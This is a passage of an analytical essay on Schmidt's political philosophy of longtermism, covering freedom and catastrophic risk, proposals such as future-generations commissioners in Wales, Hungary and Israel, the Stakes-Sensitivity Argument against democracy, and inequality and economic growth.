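The square-root weights from the earlier illustration of his ranking show how the worry arises. Suppose everyone, now and in the future, has 81 units of freedom, which count as 9 each. Taking away all the freedom of the eight billion people alive today would subtract 72 billion from the total. If this lowered extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points and left later generations free, it would add ten billion expected future people, and so 90 billion to the total. The ranking would therefore favour total oppression today. If extinction risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, however, the gain drops to about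 54 million and the ranking no longer favours oppression.

Schmidt wouldn't accept the oppressive conclusion. He notes that weak longtermism gives the future less weight, and that longtermists can add constraints on what we may do to living people. He also points out that some restrictions for the sake of the future, such as climate policy, seem right. But he relies mostly on the claim that present and future freedom usually go together.

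He calls the broader version of this claim General Convergence. Someone who wants good distributions of freedom in the long run typically has strong but defeasible reasons to protect freedom now. Institutions tend to persist, so a free society is more likely than a repressive one to have free successors. Schmidt notes that promises of a few years of dictatorship followed by "free communist heaven" have so far turned out badly. Freedom and unfreedom can also reinforce themselves, as when a rich elite buys political influence and uses it to become richer. Defending liberal institutions now also makes it harder for anyone to lock in illiberal values with AI.

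This is convincing for ordinary politics. Schmidt suspects it may not be enough for catastrophic risks, so he adds Risk Convergence, the claim that most measures against such risks are likely to preserve or even increase near-term freedom. He gives three arguments for it.

Schmidt argues that catastrophes destroy freedom, could happen soon, and are often cheap to make less likely. He cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that reducing catastrophic risk passes the cost-benefit tests of US policy even if we count only near-term benefits. This shows that governments should do more than they do now, but not that they could do everything a longtermist might want without a conflict, because the cheap measures will run out at some point. His example of COVID-19 also shows that measures against a catastrophe can reduce freedom, since part of the freedom people lost was due to lockdowns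 that governments imposed to limit the danger.

Schmidt bases another argument on a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which humanity has become infertile. Scheffler thinks many of our projects, such as doing basic research or building good institutions, would then lose much of their value. Schmidt infers that lowering extinction risk improves our present options and so makes us freer, a point similar to one he had made at the end of the 2022 interview. But extinction is certain in Scheffler's example. Cutting the risk from 17% to 16.99% seems unlikely to make a novelist's work noticeably more worthwhile, and Schmidt concedes that the argument fails once the risk is very low.

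The remaining argument uses Maria Paola Ferretti's idea that being exposed to risk is itself a loss of freedom. If your partner plans to play Russian roulette with you in your sleep sometime this year, you are less likely to be able to use your options, so you have less freedom even if the gun never fires. By the same reasoning, reducing global risk makes people freer, other things being equal.

But other things often aren't equal. Suppose emergency powers halve the chance of a catastrophe that would end everyone's options, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12. People's chance of being able to use their options then rises from about 83% to 92%. If we simply multiply freedom by that chance, the powers make living people freer only if they take away less than about 9% of what people could otherwise do.

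Schmidt and Barrett describe a case from Nick Bostrom, who asks what we should do if people could one day build nuclear weapons or pandemic pathogens in their garages. Preventing disaster might then require a global surveillance state that violates freedom and privacy on a massive scale. Schmidt and Barrett call such scenarios "horrifying" and use this one to show how longtermism and freedom could clash. Schmidt doesn't return to it in his own paper.

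Schmidt has a good initial reply based on General Convergence. A global surveillance state would be an ideal tool for a future dictator and very hard to dismantle, so people who care about long-term freedom have strong reason to fear it. Schmidt also says that, other things equal, we should choose pandemic measures that are less likely to erode liberal rights. If a less intrusive policy worked nearly as well, his view would clearly favour it.

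But suppose no such policy exists and the danger is extreme. Schmidt's telic ranking could then favour the surveillance state, because people under surveillance still have some freedom, while people who never exist add none. The deontic standard rules out only reductions in freedom that are severe and unjustifiable, and a defender of surveillance would say that these are justified. Others face this problem too. Even the libertarian Robert Nozick, as Schmidt and Barrett note, left open whether preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" could override people's rights. In Bostrom's case, the surveillance would also protect the lives of the people under it.

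A conflict between living and future people is harder to avoid when the danger lies entirely in the future. Suppose we could prevent a catastrophe in 2200 only by banning a valuable line of research now. The catastrophe wouldn't endanger anyone alive today, so the arguments from near-term catastrophe and from Ferretti wouldn't apply. On Scheffler's argument, the ban would benefit living people only to the extent that they care about what happens after them. Schmidt says that whether future people's interests take priority in principle depends on one's population ethics and decision theory, and he expects such conflicts to be uncommon in practice. He may be right that they are uncommon, but he would still need the constraints he mentions to protect living people when conflicts do occur, and he doesn't say how strong those constraints should be.

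## Can democratic institutions represent people who do not yet exist?

When the interests of living and future people conflict, only living people currently take part in deciding between them. Schmidt complained to UKrant that future generations have "no vote or representation at all" on matters such as climate change and the use of nuclear weapons. He wants to reform democracies so that they look further ahead.

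### Why he looks to institutions

Schmidt and Barrett count any social practice with rules as an institution, including customs, but write mostly about laws, policies and states. These matter partly because of their scale. The US federal government alone spent about $6 trillion in 2022. They also affect many problems at once. A competent and honest government helps with pandemics, wars and climate change, while a regime that exists to enrich a small elite will probably handle all of them badly. Institutions also persist: the US Constitution still constrains American politics, and many former colonies still struggle with institutions that their colonisers installed. New technology might make institutions last even longer, which is part of the worry about totalitarian lock-in.

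Lasting institutions also preserve mistakes, and nobody today can design good institutions for the year 2500. Schmidt and Barrett therefore distinguish two approaches. The urgent approach builds institutions as soon as possible to protect against engineered pandemics, AI and similar risks. The patient approach tries to make institutions better at improving themselves through experiments and learning.

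They also think the moral case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. That case usually starts from a duty to do good, and four familiar objections to such a duty seem to weaken when it falls on institutions:

- One person who gives up meat may make no difference, even if millions of people together would. Institutions exist partly to solve such collective action problems, though the problems can return between states.
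- The worry about gambling on tiny probabilities, discussed earlier, applies less to a large state than to a private donor.
- A duty to do a great deal of good could take over a person's life. A government has no friendships or hobbies to give up.
- People may reasonably favour their own family and friends, but we expect legislators to set such ties aside.

The replies about demandingness and partiality are weaker than the other two. Governments get their money from taxpayers, so a demanding duty on a government can become a demanding duty on its taxpayers. Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge this and claim only that the worry is less serious for governments than for individuals. They also leave open whether legislators may favour their own country's citizens. If a Dutch minister may favour Dutch people over foreigners, it isn't obvious why she couldn't also favour living Dutch people over future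 ones.

### A ministry, an ombudsperson or a third chamber

The UKrant interview mentions three ways to represent future people: a ministry, an ombudsperson who would look after their interests, and a third chamber of the Dutch parliament. The lower house makes the laws and the upper house checks them, and the third could check whether they are future-proof.

All three options appear in the journalist's words, as does the comment that a ministry or an ombudsperson would be a small but "totally doable" change. UKrant quotes Schmidt only when he asks how to reform democratic institutions and "How can we provide representation for future generations, for example?" He presumably raised the options, but the article doesn't show which he prefers or whether he would let a third chamber block a law.

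Tyler John and William MacAskill describe a chamber with that power in Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021). Every law would need the approval of both an upper house devoted to future generations and a lower house devoted to the living. Most members of the upper house would be citizens chosen at random, so that they wouldn't have to please voters or donors. Since future people can't dismiss a bad representative, John and MacAskill suggest setting members' pensions decades later, according to how well their decisions turned out. They call the proposal speculative. The pension could make members think thirty years ahead, but it gives them a much weaker reason to think about the next thousand. In one variant, the later members who set the pensions would know that their own successors would judge them in turn, which would help a little.

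UKrant's interviewer doubted that politicians would let people who can't vote set their agenda. Schmidt answered that attitudes to women, racial minorities, LGBTQ+ people and animals have changed a great deal. But most of those groups could protest and organise for themselves. Animals are the closest precedent for future people, since neither can do this, but also the least encouraging one. Schmidt and Barrett describe both as "utterly disenfranchised".

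### What happened in Wales, Hungary and Israel

According to the interview, Wales already has such an office, and Hungary and Israel each had one but got rid of it. The claim about Wales is correct. According to Minnis's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (2026), a briefing for the Welsh Parliament (the Senedd), a 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner with a seven-year term. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, took office in March 2023. He acts as a guardian of future people's interests and monitors 55 public bodies. He can make recommendations, which these bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow, but he has no veto.

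In March 2026 a Senedd committee concluded that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking, and that the law lacks the power to hold them to account. The committee wants the law reformed before the 2030 election, according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), from the commissioner's office, gives a more favourable example. All 13 local boards that coordinate public services in Wales are now assessing climate risks, up from half before Walker's 2025 report recommended changes. Walker has asked the new Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future, and his office points to similar bodies in Finland and Lithuania in *Future generations don't have a vote*.

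The interview is only half right about Hungary. The country created a separate commissioner for future generations in 2008 and merged its ombudsmen into a single office in 2012, but the role survived as a deputy's post. Parliament re-elected Gyula Bándi to it in December 2022 for another six years, according to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary (*Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations*). In his own paper, *The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations*, Bándi treats the institution as active since 2008. His term would run until late 2028, though the commissioner above him has changed. Imre Juhász held that post by June 2026, according to the news agency Report (*Imre Juhász*, 2026).

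Israel's commissioner lasted only from 2001 to 2006, according to John and MacAskill. They think the Israeli and Hungarian cases suggest that offices with a veto or similar power are too partisan to survive a change of government, and they recommend starting with weaker ones. The Welsh office fits that pattern, since critics call it weak and it has survived for ten years. Three offices are not much evidence, but they suggest that a third chamber with a veto would be hard to keep.

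Schmidt and Barrett also mention proposals at the United Nations, which published a report in 2021 that put long-term goals at the centre of its mission. The proposals included a Trusteeship Council, a Futures Lab, a Special Envoy and a Declaration on Future Generations. UN member states adopted the declaration in September 2024. In *Future Generations Report 2025*, Walker credits the Welsh law with helping to bring about "a United Nations declaration". A declaration is the easiest of the four to agree on because it gives nobody a permanent job speaking for future people.

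### Do future people have a right to a say?

Such offices might be worth having simply because they lead to better decisions. A stronger claim is that democracy requires them because future people belong to the public it should represent. Political theorists call the question of who belongs to that public the boundary problem, and Schmidt and Barrett discuss two well-known answers.

On the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it or representation in it. This seems to include future people, since our emissions will affect them. But including them raises the non-identity problem. A large climate programme would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, the people alive would be different individuals from those who would have lived without the programme. If we reject the programme,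 somebody born into a hotter world in 2200 can't say we made her worse off, because she wouldn't have existed if we had adopted it. Arguably, then, our decision didn't affect her interests in the relevant sense.

On the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a decision binds or coerces should have a say in it. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman objects that we can't rule future people, because they can repeal our laws. This is plausible for ordinary statutes, but much less so for things nobody can repeal, such as carbon dioxide already in the air or a permanent dictatorship. A defender of Beckman could reply that these are harms and not a form of rule. But then future people would have the weakest claim to a say over the decisions they can't undo.

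Some republican theorists, who think freedom means not being under anyone's uncontrolled power, have another reply. They argue that earlier generations dominate later ones because they have unchecked power over them, an idea Schmidt has written about with Andreas Bengtson. Schmidt and Barrett also note that several theorists now start from what makes democracy valuable and ask whom it should include, instead of relying on either principle.

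The same dispute arises about legitimacy, meaning a government's right to rule. Tyler John argues that whatever makes a government answerable to its citizens, such as the fact that it coerces them, also holds between generations. If he is right, a government that ignores future people may lack legitimacy. But it is hard to say how it could gain legitimacy with them, since they can't consent now and we can at most ask what they would accept.

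### The Stakes-Sensitivity Argument

So far, democracy has looked like a possible reason to care about the long term. The Stakes-Sensitivity Argument, mentioned earlier, threatens to make democracy dispensable. Its steps are roughly these:

1. When an enormous amount of value is at stake, good consequences largely outweigh other considerations, such as justice and legitimacy, in deciding which institutions to choose.
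2. When a choice between institutions significantly affects the long-term future in expectation, an enormous amount of value is at stake.
3. So in choices of that kind, consequences largely decide which institutions we should choose.

Emergencies make the first premise appealing. For example, most people would let a government commandeer private boats during a flood. The second premise relies on the number of possible future lives, so the earlier doubts about population ethics apply to it. One can also doubt that institutions can predictably change the distant future.

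Suppose a parliament votes, after a fair debate, to close a programme that monitors dangerous pathogens. Officials believe the programme lowers extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, which came to ten billion expected lives in the earlier example. We would normally say the officials must respect the vote. But the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument seems to imply that they should keep the programme running in secret if that would have the best consequences.

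Some people value democracy for its results, and others partly for its own sake, because it treats citizens as equals or lets them govern themselves. The philosopher John Halstead argues that under nearly all major theories of democracy, very high stakes can outweigh the value democracy has for its own sake. If he is right, and if decisions about the long term always have very high stakes, these theories all imply that we should judge democracy by its results in those decisions.

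Legitimacy faces a similar threat. On common views, a government's right to rule depends on citizens' consent, a fair democratic procedure, or its ability to justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Most citizens have never voted for longtermist priorities. Schmidt and Barrett mention a survey in which most laypeople and legal professionals said that the law should protect future people much more than it does. That is encouraging, but people who want more protection in general may still oppose a particular costly policy.

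Schmidt and Barrett also discuss Ross Mittiga, who argues that high stakes can change what counts as legitimate. Governments used emergency powers during COVID-19 that would normally have been illegitimate, and Mittiga thinks climate change may be an ongoing emergency of that kind. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that many theorists would agree. A state can lose legitimacy by doing terrible things, but few people think it can earn legitimacy just by doing enough good.

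Schmidt and Barrett leave the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument open, but Schmidt has used a version of it elsewhere. In his paper with Daan Juijn, he suggests that high stakes could turn a reason to reduce inequality into an overall duty, even for people who aren't consequentialists. Redistributing income is a much milder conclusion than overriding a parliament, but both arguments rely on the same first premise.

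One weakness of the comparison with emergencies is that emergencies end. After a flood, requisitioned boats go back to their owners. But the long-term future will always contain an enormous amount of value, so an exception made for high stakes could become the normal way of governing.

### Why he rejects authoritarian answers

Schmidt thinks authoritarian government is worse than democracy even if only results matter. He told UKrant that people who favour it "pick and choose examples" where authoritarian countries do somewhat better. He said that a systematic comparison shows such countries are no better equipped to deal with climate change and certainly no better at preventing nuclear war.

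The chapter includes evidence that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records, which even some defenders of authoritarian climate policy admit. Democracies also seem to fight each other less and to have better human rights records. Schmidt and Barrett think a government that declared a permanent emergency for the sake of the future would create the danger of long-term totalitarian rule that longtermists fear.

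They also cite a strong positive correlation between democracy and scores on an index of "intergenerational solidarity", the only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals. The index comes from Roman Krznaric's book *The Good Ancestor* and combines national statistics on the environment, the economy and society, such as carbon footprints, savings and child mortality. These statistics can show how well a country looks after the next generation or two, but they hardly measure its preparation for rare catastrophes. The correlation also doesn't show that democracy causes the higher scores, since rich countries are more often democracies and can more easily afford good schools and hospitals.

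Schmidt concedes that existing democracies do far too little for the future. Elections reward politicians for benefits that voters can see before the next vote. John and MacAskill add that voters find it easier to judge a politician's recent record than how well the politician has prepared for something new, and that people oppose long-term plans they expect a later government to abandon.

Voters may also not know enough. The Condorcet Jury Theorem is a classic argument for trusting them. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. With a 40% chance each, that falls to about 2%. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that the great difficulty of questions about the distant future is a reason to leave them to experts. They argue that experts may be hardly better than anyone else,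 in which case we might do better to rely on a large and varied group. But according to the theorem, a large group helps only if its members are more likely than not to be right, and nobody knows whether they are on such questions.

### Inequality, elite capture and growth

Democracies can also fail future generations because a few people gain too much influence over government. This is one reason Schmidt and Juijn, in *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (2023), favour reducing income inequality in rich countries on every time horizon, though they call the case for the longest horizon somewhat speculative.

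Schmidt and Juijn's main worry here is elite capture, in which wealthy people and firms bend public institutions to their own interests. Captured institutions tend to invest less in public goods. Schmidt and Juijn compare good institutions to a strong immune system that helps against whatever threat comes along. They expect industries such as oil, gas and weapons, which have well-organised lobbies, to push mostly for short-term interests. Inequality may also reduce trust and increase polarisation, which makes conflict more likely. One study they cite found that more equal countries have lower death rates in natural disasters, after adjusting for national income. They acknowledge that much of this evidence is correlational, and that natural disasters differ from threats to all of humanity.

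A far-sighted elite might do better than the public, since rich donors already fund a good deal of work on existential risk and rich people may be more patient. Schmidt and Juijn reply that wanting a good return on an investment in ten years is very different from caring about people in a thousand years. They also say that reducing income inequality would still leave enough large fortunes to fund the philanthropy. But those fortunes could also fund lobbying. To prevent elite capture, a government might need to reduce wealth inequality or limit what money can buy in politics, and the paper deliberately leaves the choice of measures open.

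Cowen would put growth first. If the US economy had grown one percentage point less per year between 1870 and 1990, he points out, the America of 1990 would have been no richer than the Mexico of 1990. After 500 years, a country growing at 4% a year will have doubled its income about seven more times than one growing at 3%. But each doubling seems to add a similar amount to life satisfaction, so the gain in wellbeing is much smaller than the gain in income. If a doubling adds 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, as Schmidt and Juijn suppose for illustration, the faster-growing country ends up about 0.7 points ahead.

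Cowen's argument counts against equality only if equality slows growth, and Schmidt and Juijn think inequality is more likely to slow it. They rely mainly on a 2014 OECD study of rich countries, in which a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100, was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. Earlier studies were split fairly evenly, so Schmidt and Juijn advise caution. The OECD study also found that growth depended on how far the poorest 40% had fallen behind, and that the very rich getting richer did not slow it. The worry about elite capture, however, is about the very rich. A policy that raised the incomes of poorer households could speed up growth and still leave the rich with all their political influence.

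Schmidt and Juijn don't settle whether economic growth makes humanity safer. Growth can fund vaccines and clean energy, and people cooperate more readily when everyone can gain. But it can also speed up dangerous technologies and leave less time to make them safe. In UKrant, Schmidt said he is "probably more positive about economic growth than most people", because it tends to produce stable, more cooperative societies, though he also called it "hugely important" to decarbonise growth and think about the distribution of income and wealth. So he agrees with Cowen that growth matters, but not that it makes inequality a side issue.
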